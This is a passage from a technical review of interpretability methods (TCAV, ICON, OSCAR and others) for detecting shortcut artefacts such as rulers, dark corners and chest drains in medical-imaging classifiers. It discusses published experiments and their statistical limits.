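Nicolson (2024) describes the same experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, and explains why accuracy was low when random images served as negatives. Random images work as negatives only if the concept is rare, and these signs are common. Irregular dots and globules, for instance, appear in 390 of derm7pt's 823 melanomas and naevi, or 47%. If 47% of the negatives show the sign, a perfect detector would get all the positives right but only 53% of the negatives, and would score about 76%. The observed accuracies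 were well below that and stayed low with the "absent" negatives, so contaminated negatives are only part of the problem. The signs are also harder than the artefacts to separate with a flat boundary, which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to the artefacts' simplicity.

The "absent" negatives introduced a new problem. Regular and irregular streaks have opposed meanings, so their vectors should point in opposite directions, or at least be less similar to each other than to the vectors for other signs. The thesis gives the average cosine similarities at one late layer:

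| Regular and irregular forms of | Random negatives | "Absent" negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular structures | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Pigmentation | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Dots and globules | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Streaks | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pigment network | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| *Same concept, different negatives* | *0.27 to 0.33* | *0.33 to 0.43* |

When the negative examples were images labelled "absent" for a sign, the vector for one form of the sign was often most similar to the vector for its opposite form. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with the vector for every other sign. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the two forms share the same negatives, and conclude that the vectors do not represent the signs they are labelled with.

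That conclusion may be too strong. Regular and irregular streaks are both streaks, so two vectors that contrast them with images without streaks should be somewhat similar even if both are accurate. A similarity of 0.07 to 0.13 is also small, though even two vectors for the same concept reach only about 0.4. The similarities still show that a vector labelled "irregular streaks" partly represents streaks of any kind, and a TCAV score cannot separate that part from the irregularity.

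With random negatives, the vector for irregular streaks is instead most similar to those for irregular pigment network (0.14), atypical pigmentation (0.13) and irregular dots and globules (0.12). These signs all occur more often in melanomas, so the vectors may share a direction that separates melanomas from other lesions.

Such a shared direction would explain why the TCAV scores looked much the same with either set of negatives, even though some of the vectors trained with random negatives were no better than guessing. The scores for many of the clinical signs were also consistent across layers, and the irregular forms scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. If every vector points partly towards melanoma, it can raise the melanoma output at every layer without representing its own sign well. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could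 produce meaningful scores.

### Which positions the artefact vectors draw on

The artefact vectors were more accurate, and their spatial norms were closer to what the researchers expected. At every layer, the norms for the clinical signs were highest in the centre, where the lesion is. In the earlier layers tested, the norms for dark corners were high in the corners, and those for dark borders were high along the top edge. In later layers, the patterns became less distinct and the accuracy for both artefacts fell.

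Dark borders can occur on any side, so high norms along the top suggested that the example images were biased. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped these images horizontally, vertically or both, then retrained all the artefact vectors. The vectors became more accurate for all three artefacts, which supports the suspicion of bias. But the norms for dark borders hardly changed, becoming slightly less one-sided in only some layers. The researchers concluded that the network itself encodes dark borders asymmetrically. A vector for dark borders may therefore still provide little information about a border along the bottom of the image.

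### The scores for each artefact

The thesis plots the artefact scores for layers 3.4, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.1 of ResNet-50, the last four blocks before the final one, 4.2. The first digit gives the block's group, out of four, and the second gives its position in that group, counting from zero. Without flips, the scores were often not significant, which the researchers describe as "little evidence" that the network is sensitive to the artefacts. With flips, more layers gave significant scores, but the researchers called the results "still fairly inconclusive".

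Nicolson and colleagues write that the network appears sensitive to dark corners, but that the evidence is weak because the scores varied widely between vectors. They do not say in their summary whether dark corners raised or lowered the melanoma output.

A TCAV result can be statistically significant even when the scores vary widely between vectors. Suppose 30 dark-corner vectors have an average score of 0.71 and 30 random vectors average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in both groups. The t-test gives a p-value just below 0.01, so the concept passes. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the dark-corner vectors score below 0.5, and an analyst who had trained only one vector could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. Adding negative examples might not have reduced the spread much, since *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* found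 that TCAV scores can stay unstable even when the vectors become stable.

The ruler scores at two layers contradict each other. The score at layer 3.4 was above the null score, suggesting that rulers raise the melanoma output, but the score at layer 4.2 was below the null score, suggesting that rulers lower the output. The vectors' accuracy differed by less than 1% between the layers, which gave no reason to prefer either result, so Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers.

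The reference to layer 4.2 may be a mistake for 4.1, since the plot of scores doesn't include layer 4.2 and the same researchers left it out of their ImageNet experiments. If they did test layer 4.2, which has no non-linearity after it, each ruler vector must have scored exactly 0 or 1, as Rahman and colleagues found at the same point in their own ResNet-50 classifiers. An average below the null score would then mean only that most of the 30 vectors pointed away from the melanoma direction.

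**Dark borders.** The plot includes scores for dark borders, with and without flips, at the same four layers. Nicolson and colleagues note that flipped vectors reached significance more often for the artefacts in general, but they draw no conclusion about dark borders in their summary. A single score might not describe this artefact well. In Yan and colleagues' heatmap groups, dark borders appeared with both melanoma and benign predictions. If a network responds differently to different kinds of border, a vector fitted to all of them will mix the responses.

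### What the design leaves open

Nobody knows whether this network relies on rulers or dark corners. Nicolson and colleagues presented the experiment as an illustration of their checks, and had no independent measure of reliance to compare with the scores. The contradictory ruler scores could mean that the network ignores rulers, or that it uses them but the ruler vectors point in poor directions. They did not test the network on images with rulers added or removed, which would have given some evidence either way.

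The probe images also came from a different collection (derm7pt) than the training images (ISIC 2019). The artefact vectors separated derm7pt images with rulers from those without, but the experiment does not show that they would do the same in ISIC 2019, where the cameras may differ and the rulers may look different. The random negatives probably came from derm7pt too, because if they had come from ISIC 2019, the classifiers could have separated the two sets by collection, and the accuracies for clinical signs would have been much higher than 50 to 65%.

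Another weakness is that the ruler vector may partly represent melanoma. Delzer and Bender advise usually training an artefact's vector on images from a single class, so that it does not also point towards signs of the disease. Nicolson and colleagues describe no such restriction. Training the vector only on benign images, with and without rulers, would avoid this problem but leave fewer examples.

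The experiment also covers a single trained network, so it does not show whether other networks trained on ISIC 2019 would give similar scores.

### A later test on networks with known targets

The closest later test, by Rahman and colleagues, examined clinical signs rather than artefacts, but it included transformers and networks whose correct answer was known in advance. They trained 16 classifiers to detect one sign each, with three ResNet-50 networks and one ViT-B/16 vision transformer for each of four signs: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures. To keep the classifiers from relying on other signs, they paired training images that differed in the target sign but were similar in the other six checklist signs and had the same melanoma label.

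They then ran TCAV on each network for all seven signs, in eight settings that combined two layers, two ways of choosing the concept images and two groups of target images. TCAV passed if, in at least six of the eight settings, the sign the network had learned to detect had the highest average score and differed significantly from random vectors.

| Network | Targets that TCAV recovered |
|---|---|
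| ResNet-50 | 11 of 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0 of 4 |

The result for ResNet-50 is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. One model supplied the labels both for training the networks and for choosing the concept images, so any errors would have affected both in the same way. The target also determined the network's whole output, whereas a ruler would have at most a small effect on a melanoma diagnosis.

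TCAV may have failed on the transformers partly because the researchers averaged the activations over all the patches of an image before fitting the vectors. ViT-B/16 computes its output from a single extra position, the class token, so a vector fitted to the average may miss what the output depends on. Building the vectors differently might work better. The experiment included only four transformers, so it does not show that TCAV fails on this design in general, but it gives no support for using TCAV there.

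Software settings mattered too. Rahman and colleagues also tried Captum's version of TCAV with its default settings, on the last of their two layers. Almost 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, and it recovered none of the three targets they tested. Another method, which changed the signs in artificially generated images and measured the response, recovered all 16 targets.

The researchers also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had no real diagnosis to learn. Its largest TCAV effect, measured as the distance between a concept's average score and the null score, was still 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. This can happen because TCAV ignores the size of the slopes. The result comes from a single network, but it suggests that a high score may not mean the concept matters to the diagnosis.

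Rahman and colleagues compared TCAV effects between networks of the same design that differed only in their random training seed. The average rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean that the effects came in the same order, compared with 0.88 for the method based on generated images. Their version of TCAV differs from that of Nicolson and colleagues, and part of the disagreement comes from the layers where every score is 0 or 1. Even so, the low correlation makes it doubtful that a second ResNet-50 trained on ISIC 2019 would reproduce the scores for rulers and dark corners.

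## Checking the test on models with planted artefacts

Nobody knows whether the network in the melanoma experiment relied on rulers, so nobody can tell whether its contradictory ruler scores were wrong. Doctors evaluate a new blood test on patients already known to have or not have the illness, and count the cases it misses and the healthy people it flags. Evaluating TCAV in the same way requires some networks known to rely on an artefact and others known not to.

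Researchers can make such networks by planting an artefact. They add a mark, such as a few letters of text, to the training images of one class before training the network as usual. The mark predicts the class perfectly and is easy to detect, so the network tends to learn it. They train another network on unmarked images for comparison. Kim and colleagues' captions and the timestamps in *Navigating Neural Space* were also planted artefacts, but neither experiment was designed to measure both missed reliance and false alarms.

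### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used planted artefacts to test TCAV as well as heatmaps, which earlier studies had already tested this way. The team included Been Kim, one of the designers of TCAV. They considered an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the picture, and asked whether an explanation method would reveal the problem.

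The three tasks were sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development (12,282 training images), grading arthritis in X-rays of knees (5,778 images), and recognising ten breeds of dog in photographs. The planted artefacts were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. For example, every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group had the tag. The researchers trained five networks with different random seeds for each condition, using ResNet-50 and a smaller six-layer design.

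Planting an artefact does not guarantee that a network relies on it, so they measured reliance with a spurious score. For an artefact planted in class j,

spurious score = P(prediction with the artefact added is j | prediction without it is not j).

Suppose a network assigns 160 clean hand X-rays to groups other than pre-puberty. If pasting the tag onto each X-ray changes 144 of the predictions to pre-puberty, the score is 144/160, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The score is a simple intervention test, and it works well here because a tag is easy to paste onto an X-ray. Adding a convincing ruler to a photograph of a real lesion takes more care.

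### How TCAV performed

For the hand X-rays, the researchers tested the planted artefacts alongside six clinical concepts, which were the joints and bones that radiologists inspect to judge a child's age. A radiologist labelled the images, 325 for each concept. The researchers computed vectors at every hidden layer and repeated the fitting 100 times. They then compared sets of TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution, and judged each method on three measures:

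| Measure | Question | Reported result for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Does the method find the artefact when the analyst tests for it by name? | Yes for the tag and stripes, no for blur |
| Cause for concern | Does anything look wrong when the analyst tests only other concepts? | No, for any of the artefacts |
| False alarm | Does the method blame the artefact in a network that does not rely on it? | Rarely |

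The result in the second row follows from TCAV scoring each concept separately, so that a high score for the tag has no effect on the score for the wrist. A network can also use the wrist in ordinary X-rays and still switch to the tag whenever one is present. Likewise, the scores for clinical signs in Lucieri and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier agreed with dermatology, but a network that relied heavily on rulers could have produced the same scores.

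However, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. If the comparison used one score for each of the six clinical concepts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could reach significance only when the two sets of scores barely overlapped, so it could have missed a small change in the clinical scores.

The finding about false alarms is the least secure of the three. The researchers define a method as doing badly on this measure when normal and spurious networks give similar explanations for images with the artefact. Their table shows no significant difference between the two, which by that definition would count against TCAV. Yet in the text they conclude the opposite, that the normal networks' scores showed no reliance on the artefacts. Other experiments give less reason for confidence that TCAV avoids false alarms. Pfau and colleagues got significant results for every seemingly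 unrelated pair of concept and class they tried, and Rahman and colleagues found large TCAV effects in a network trained on shuffled labels.

TCAV may still produce fewer false alarms than heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 in networks that relied on the tag, depending on the heatmap method, and still 0.46 to 0.61 in networks that did not. A bright patch over an artefact is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it. This also weakens the evidence from the heatmap groups that Yan and colleagues used to find dark corners and rulers.

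### Whether people noticed the problem

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using different explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model, but only 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Only some participants received an explicit warning about possible artefacts. Each rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

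| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (a heatmap) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2. Without the warning, TCAV users were more hesitant about it than people who saw no explanation (a median of 3, compared with 4). The medians are fairly noisy, though, and people who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious network higher than the normal one. The study is also weak evidence of how a dermatologist would use TCAV, because the task involved dogs and many participants had little or no experience with machine learning.

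### From planted artefacts to natural ones

Dark corners and rulers resemble the tag and stripes more than the blur. A person can see them, name them and collect examples, so TCAV has a reasonable chance of representing them. A faint shadow at the edge of the frame is harder because it is closer to the blur, and slight differences between cameras are harder still. Bissoto, Valle and Avila thought cues like these were the more likely source of bias in skin-lesion networks, so TCAV may be weakest on the cues they suspected.

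Natural artefacts also have a looser link to the diagnosis. The tag always meant "pre-puberty", whereas rulers and dark corners appear beside both melanomas and benign lesions. Correlation alone does not show this difference. In *Navigating Neural Space*, the timestamp appeared on only 1% of the melanoma images. Assuming about 4,500 melanomas among the 25,331 ISIC 2019 images, its correlation with melanoma was about 0.09, lower than the 0.14 for real rulers. Yet one network's accuracy was only 0.28 when every test image had a timestamp. Every training image with a timestamp showed a melanoma, so the network could safely give the timestamp a lot of weight. In the invented ruler table, a ruler raises the chance of melanoma only from 17% to 33%, which justifies a much smaller shift in the score.

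A network trained on natural images may therefore rely on rulers only partly. If adding a ruler changed 30% of its benign diagnoses to melanoma, its spurious score would be 0.3. That would be a serious clinical fault, but Adebayo and colleagues classify only networks with scores below 0.1 or above 0.85. Their results show that TCAV can detect near-total reliance on a visible artefact, but not how weak the reliance can become before TCAV misses it.

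Planted artefacts are also easier to represent with a concept vector. The researchers pasted the same tag onto each image, regardless of what else the image showed, so a vector for the tag has few other differences to pick up. Real rulers vary in design and position, and their vectors are prone to entanglement, which *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes as a general weakness of concept vectors. Planted tags largely avoid this problem, so success with them probably overstates how well TCAV would work with rulers.

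The best layer for finding a planted artefact may also differ from the best layer for finding a natural one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which planted noise, spread over the whole image, appeared as a shortcut in early layers, while a small red square appeared in later ones. Dark corners are also confined to small areas, but Nicolson and colleagues' vectors for them became less accurate in later layers.

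### Searching the images for artefacts to test

The most serious limitation of TCAV in Adebayo and colleagues' results is that it cannot detect an artefact the analyst has not thought to test for. One response is to have a program propose artefacts to test for.

An early method, Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE), cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and runs TCAV on each group. ACE can find an artefact only if segmentation isolates it. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation programs on their marked images. The programs isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur.

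Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, use language instead. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, writes 16 descriptions of each unlabelled image. Another model, CLIP, converts images and descriptions into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the picture. Each description c of image x then gets the score

R(c, x) = log [exp(t · v(x)/τ) / Σ exp(t · v(x′)/τ)],

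where t represents the description, v(x) represents the image, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all the images x′ in a batch. "A skin lesion" scores poorly because it fits every dermoscopic image about equally well, while "orange circular marker" scores well if it fits this image better than the others. Further training makes the model more likely to write high-scoring descriptions, and the cycle runs ten times.

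The researchers trained the model on photographs of plants and animals, then applied it unchanged to 29,967 ISIC images. Many of the benign lesions in this set have coloured patches beside them. The researchers gave the model no information about the patches, but its descriptions included "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture".

They next used the descriptions to clean the training data. A filter flagged 6,463 images as containing patches, with a precision of 95.5% (the share of flagged images that did contain patches) and a recall of 83.4% (the share of patch images that it found). They removed the flagged images, retrained their classifier and pasted patches onto malignant test images that it had previously classified correctly. The patches caused errors in 74.9% of these images before the cleaning and 59.9% afterwards.

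This is encouraging evidence that a program can describe an unsuspected artefact. It is weaker evidence that a program can detect reliance automatically, because the researchers used existing labels to decide which groups of descriptions to filter on. These labels identified a collection of benign lesions photographed with patches. Without those labels, a person would have had to read the descriptions and recognise the patches as a problem. The classifier was also a simple logistic regression based on how well each image matched the descriptions, not a deep network trained to diagnose melanoma.

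The error rate remained high after the cleaning. Judging by the precision and recall, about 1,200 patch images stayed in the training set, which may partly explain this. Both error rates are closely related to the spurious score, since they measure how often adding a patch turns a malignant diagnosis into a benign one. They are roughly 0.75 and 0.60, within the range that Adebayo and colleagues left out, so partial reliance on a natural artefact occurs in practice.

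### Searching the network instead

A description of the images can show that patches are common, but not whether a particular network uses them. Other methods start from the network's heatmaps or activations.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the heatmaps of many images by similarity so that a person can inspect each group, much as Yan and colleagues did. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on several image collections with strong confounders, including planted ones, and found that it performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between confounder and class. The second condition is a particular drawback because networks learn a link most readily when it has few exceptions.

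Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare heatmaps between networks. Their method, OSCAR, can work even when people cannot see the cue, but it needs a label for some attribute that might be producing it, such as the patient's sex. It uses three networks:

- the network under test
- a baseline trained for the same diagnosis, on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are unrelated
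- a network trained to predict the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each network. It then removes the part of the first and third rankings that the baseline can explain. If R_T, R_B and R_A are the rankings for the tested, baseline and attribute networks, a linear regression of R_T on R_B leaves the residuals e_T, and a regression of R_A on R_B leaves e_A. The partial correlation is

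ρ = corr(e_T, e_A).

A high value means that, compared with the baseline, the tested network gives extra weight to the same regions as the network that predicts sex.

The researchers tried this on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, using training data in which sex almost determined the label. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 and fell as the researchers added images that broke the pattern. A simple classifier fitted to the activations was much less sensitive to the change. For a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays, it predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.924 when the training data were heavily skewed and 0.909 when they were balanced. Sex was about equally well encoded in both networks, although the one trained on skewed data performed far worse on its weakest group of patients.

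For skin lesions, the attribute could be the hospital or camera that produced each image, which image collections sometimes record. OSCAR might then expose a difference between cameras that nobody could name, which TCAV could not do. However, OSCAR assumes that images are roughly aligned, so that a region means the same thing in all of them. Dark corners meet this assumption, but rulers can appear anywhere in the frame. Two networks can also use the same region without using the same cue. The 0.76 to 0.97 range also comes from extreme training data, with only 25 exceptions among every 5,000 images of a class in the faces and chest X-rays, so it has the same limitation as the planted tags.

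Some methods search the activations for directions without using concept labels. Some of these use techniques such as principal component analysis to split the activations into recurring patterns. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that a person still has to work out what each direction represents, and that there may be no direction that corresponds to the artefact.

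They propose a partly automatic procedure for an analyst who has found a few images with an artefact. The analyst fits a first concept vector v to them and gives every other image the score v · f(x). The images with the highest scores are the most likely to contain the artefact, so the analyst checks those by hand, corrects their labels and fits the vector again. Someone still has to notice the first dozen images with rulers, for example, but the procedure could then expand them into a probe set of hundreds without anyone looking through the whole collection.

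Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a language model for the inspection. Their task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up clearly in later images, so a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a network with a pneumothorax AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them.

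The researchers broke an image network's activations down into 12,288 features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input using only a few features. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. A language model then described what each feature highlighted and scored from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a misleading cue. The researchers gave the model no labels for drains and told it only to look for cues that were not themselves evidence of the disease. It scored 38 features 8 or higher, including ones for drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black strip along the border.

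The flagged features helped the researchers improve a classifier. They first trained one on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. Its accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. When the researchers penalised reliance on directions derived from the flagged features, several versions matched or exceeded the balanced result. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by four percentage points, and small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

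Of these methods, this one comes closest to answering the objection that an analyst can test only the artefacts they think of. It found image borders, which are similar to the dark borders in dermoscopy, without anyone specifying them in advance. But it considered only features that separated the two classes well, and in this training set the drain separated them perfectly. Rulers correlate so weakly with melanoma in ISIC 2019 that a ruler feature might not have ranked in the top 120. The analyst must also still test whether the diagnosis depends on a flagged feature.

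Testing a long list of candidates raises the risk of false alarms, just as testing several layers does. With 38 independent tests at a threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%. An analyst who takes candidates from a program therefore needs a stricter threshold, and should confirm any positive results on images not used in the search.

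## Separating what the model learned from correlations in the audit images

A concept test can raise a false alarm when an artefact is correlated with the diagnosis in the audit images (labelled images from outside the training set). Suppose a layer contains information about melanoma but none about rulers. Half of the audit images show melanomas, and rulers appear beside 90% of the melanomas and 10% of the benign lesions. If the layer's activations indicate the right diagnosis for 80% of each group, a classifier can detect rulers by predicting one whenever the activations indicate melanoma. It will be right for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the images. The resulting ruler vector points towards melanoma, so its TCAV score will probably be high too, although the network has learned nothing about rulers.

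Test images drawn at random from the same collection as the training images can inherit its correlations and repeat its biases, which makes audit results hard to interpret. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier studies for using such test images.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

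Rane, Simnacher and colleagues propose a remedy in *ICON decomposition* (August 2026). CAVs and linear probes (classifiers trained to predict a concept from the activations) handle one concept at a time. ICON (Independent Canonical concept) analyses all the labelled concepts and the diagnosis together, and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations across images each one accounts for.

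The analyst starts with two tables that have one row per audit image. H contains the activations, and C contains the labels for q concepts and the diagnosis y:

C = [c₁, c₂, …, c_q, y].

Every column is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Next, a method called partial least squares looks for a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as much as possible:

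maximise Cov(Hu, Cv), with ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ = 1.

If rulers and ink often appear together, v may have nonzero weights for both. The program subtracts the part of each table that its weighted sum accounts for, then searches what remains for another pair. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

Each pair then receives a share of the layer's variance. Let hᵢ be the weighted sum of activations in pair i, and let γᵢ list how strongly each activation follows it. A linear regression of hᵢ on all the labels explains a proportion Rᵢ² of its variance. The share is

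‖γᵢ‖² Var(hᵢ) Rᵢ² / Var(H),

where Var(H) is the variance of all the activations added together.

The last step divides this share among the individual labels. The program ranks them by their squared weights in v and adds them to the regression one at a time, starting with the largest. Each label gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the labels already included. If that increase is ΔSSᵢₖ for label k, its share of the layer is

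‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H),

added up over all the pairs. Whatever no label explains is the unexplained share, so the shares of the concepts, the diagnosis and the unexplained part always add up to 1.

The arithmetic is simplest for a layer with a single activation, such as a melanoma score. There is then only one pair, and a label's share is just the increase in R² when it enters the regression. Here are three invented networks and two labels, ruler and diagnosis, with a correlation of 0.5 in the audit images:

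| What the score follows | Correlation with diagnosis | Correlation with ruler | Diagnosis share | Ruler share | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion only | 0.80 | 0.40 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| The ruler only | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0% | 64% | 36% |
| Both, the lesion more | 0.75 | 0.60 | 56% | 7% | 37% |

In the first network, the diagnosis has the larger weight, so it enters first and explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the score. The ruler then adds nothing, because its correlation of 0.4 with the score is exactly what its correlation with the diagnosis would produce (0.5 × 0.8). An analysis of rulers alone would have attributed 0.4², or 16%, to them. The same calculation works for two artefacts, such as a ruler that the network uses and an ink mark that often appears with it.

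### The microscope test on skin images

To test ICON on networks with a known shortcut, Rane and colleagues added a lens artefact to melanoma images in ISIC 2019. They first removed 795 images that already showed a microscope lens, presumably as a dark circular frame. They then trained ten VGG-16 networks on versions of the dataset in which 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images had the artefact. The correlation between the artefact and melanoma was 0.30 in the 10% version and about 0.93 in the 90% version.

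The networks relied on the artefact more as it became more common. The experimenters measured reliance as the difference in accuracy between test images with the artefact inserted at the network's own rate and the same images without it. It was 0.4 percentage points for the 10% network and 10.3 points for the 90% network.

The experimenters then ran ICON on all ten networks with the same 2,459 test images, in which 10% of the melanomas had the artefact. The artefact's share of the ICON scores rose from about 0 to 44% as the networks relied on it more. With linear probes and two versions of TCAV, its share changed by only 2 to 15 percentage points. Because the experimenters rescaled every method's scores to add up to 1 across nine artefacts and nine diagnostic classes, the 44% is a share of the variance that these labels explained. It is also based on only about 44 images with the artefact,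 if melanomas make up about 18% of the test images, as they do in the whole collection.

In a second test, to check for false alarms, the experimenters ran ICON on the network trained without the artefact, using test sets in which the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% at both of the last two layers in every test set, while the other methods gave it 5 to 12%. The probes' score rose steadily with the correlation, while the TCAV scores stayed high but fluctuated.

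In the third test, the experimenters added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to a growing share of the test images that contained the lens artefact. They examined the network trained with the lens artefact in 40% of melanomas. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, even when the timestamp's correlation with the lens artefact reached about 0.95. The probes' score rose with the correlation. Ordinary TCAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets, and TCAV with pattern-based vectors, which do not separate correlated concepts, stayed at about 9%.

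These comparisons are somewhat unfair to TCAV. With 18 labels, an uninformative method would give each one about 5.6%, and some of TCAV's "high" scores are close to that. The tests also used the model's last two layers, and at the output layer a vector's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. TCAV might have done better at earlier layers.

The artefact may also affect the clean network's diagnoses. Rane and colleagues assume that it does not, because the network's training images did not contain it. But Wegley and colleagues found dark corners or frames in 36% of the ISIC 2019 training images, or about 9,000, far more than the 795 that the experimenters removed. If the inserted lens looks like a dark frame, the clean network may have learned something about it from the remaining images. Networks can also respond to marks that were absent from their training images. The experimenters could have checked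 the assumption by adding the lens to clean images and measuring how much this network's diagnoses changed.

ICON also assigned shares to natural artefacts. In a VGG-16 trained on the original images, camera reflections received 9.8% at the layer before the output, adhesive patches 3.4%, skin markings 3.0% and red colour 2.8%. Only reflections (4.0%) and red colour (2.8%) remained notable at the output. Rulers were not among the artefacts reported, but this is weak evidence that the network ignored them, because the labels, from Pahde and colleagues, may be incomplete. The labels mark rulers in 260 images. If that number covers the whole collection, it is about 1% of the images, while Wegley and colleagues found rulers in 14%. Thousands of images with rulers would then count as having none, which would shrink the share assigned to rulers.

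### What the unexplained share can reveal

Unlike TCAV, ICON measures how much of a network's behaviour the tested concepts leave unexplained. In the skin networks, the 18 labels left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer examined. At the output, the unexplained share was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained with the lens artefact in 40% of melanomas.

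A large unexplained share can be harmless. A network that relies on the appearance of the lesion will respond to differences in colour and texture that a label such as "melanoma" does not record. But the unexplained share could also include the effect of an artefact that nobody labelled, such as a slight colour cast from one camera. Rane and colleagues note that the share shows that something is missing but does not identify it.

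An artefact's share of the explained variance can also be misleading when the labels explain little of the total. If the labels explain only 20% of a layer's variance, an artefact with 44% of the explained part accounts for 8.8% of the whole. Analysts therefore need the figures from before rescaling as well.

### Errors in simulated images

The true contribution of each concept in a real network is unknown, so the researchers also used ToyBrains, a program that generates small images of coloured shapes. Of 100 concepts, they set 15 to affect the images, including two confounders that also affected the outcome. Another 60 did not affect the images but correlated with one of the 15. The researchers defined a concept's true contribution as the proportion of a layer's variance that came from setting that concept's value directly while everything else varied at random.

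They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. They compared ICON with seven other methods:

- linear probes
- TCAV with ordinary vectors
- TCAV with pattern-based vectors
- marginal R², the variance that a concept explains by itself
- standardised regression coefficients
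- partial R², the loss in explained variance when a concept is left out of the full regression
- Shapley R², a concept's average contribution over every possible order of entry.

| Layer | ICON's median error | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.33 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One before the output | 0.23 | 0.38 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.16 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

At the first of these layers, linear probes had an error of 0.69 and TCAV with pattern-based vectors had an error of 0.75. Much of the difference came from concepts that the network could not have used. When the correlation between such a concept and a real one rose from 0 to 0.6, the score from linear probes grew by a factor of 7 to 12, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for ICON.

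The simulation favours ICON in two ways. First, it defines the truth as a share of the layer's variance, which ICON estimates but probes and TCAV were never meant to measure. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scale accounts for part of those methods' error. Second, the 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, so the simulation never included two correlated artefacts that both affected the network. That is the case where giving the shared variance to the stronger artefact does the most harm.

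ICON's advantage also depended on testing many concepts. With 100 concepts, the error one layer before the output reached 0.72 for linear probes and 0.85 for TCAV with pattern-based vectors, while ICON's stayed at about 0.3 or below. With ten or fewer concepts, partial R² did as well as ICON. An analyst testing the seven usual dermoscopy artefacts might therefore gain little from ICON, the more complicated method, but the skin experiment did not include partial R² and so could not test this.

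### Checking ICON's answers on brain scans

ICON's results are useful only if they predict what happens in a separate test. Rane and colleagues trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Men were more common among the binge drinkers (the correlation between sex and drinking was 0.23). The network classified 60.0% of people correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, with drinking explaining almost nothing further. Linear probes also ranked sex highly, but they gave weight to drinking, body-mass index and past addiction too.

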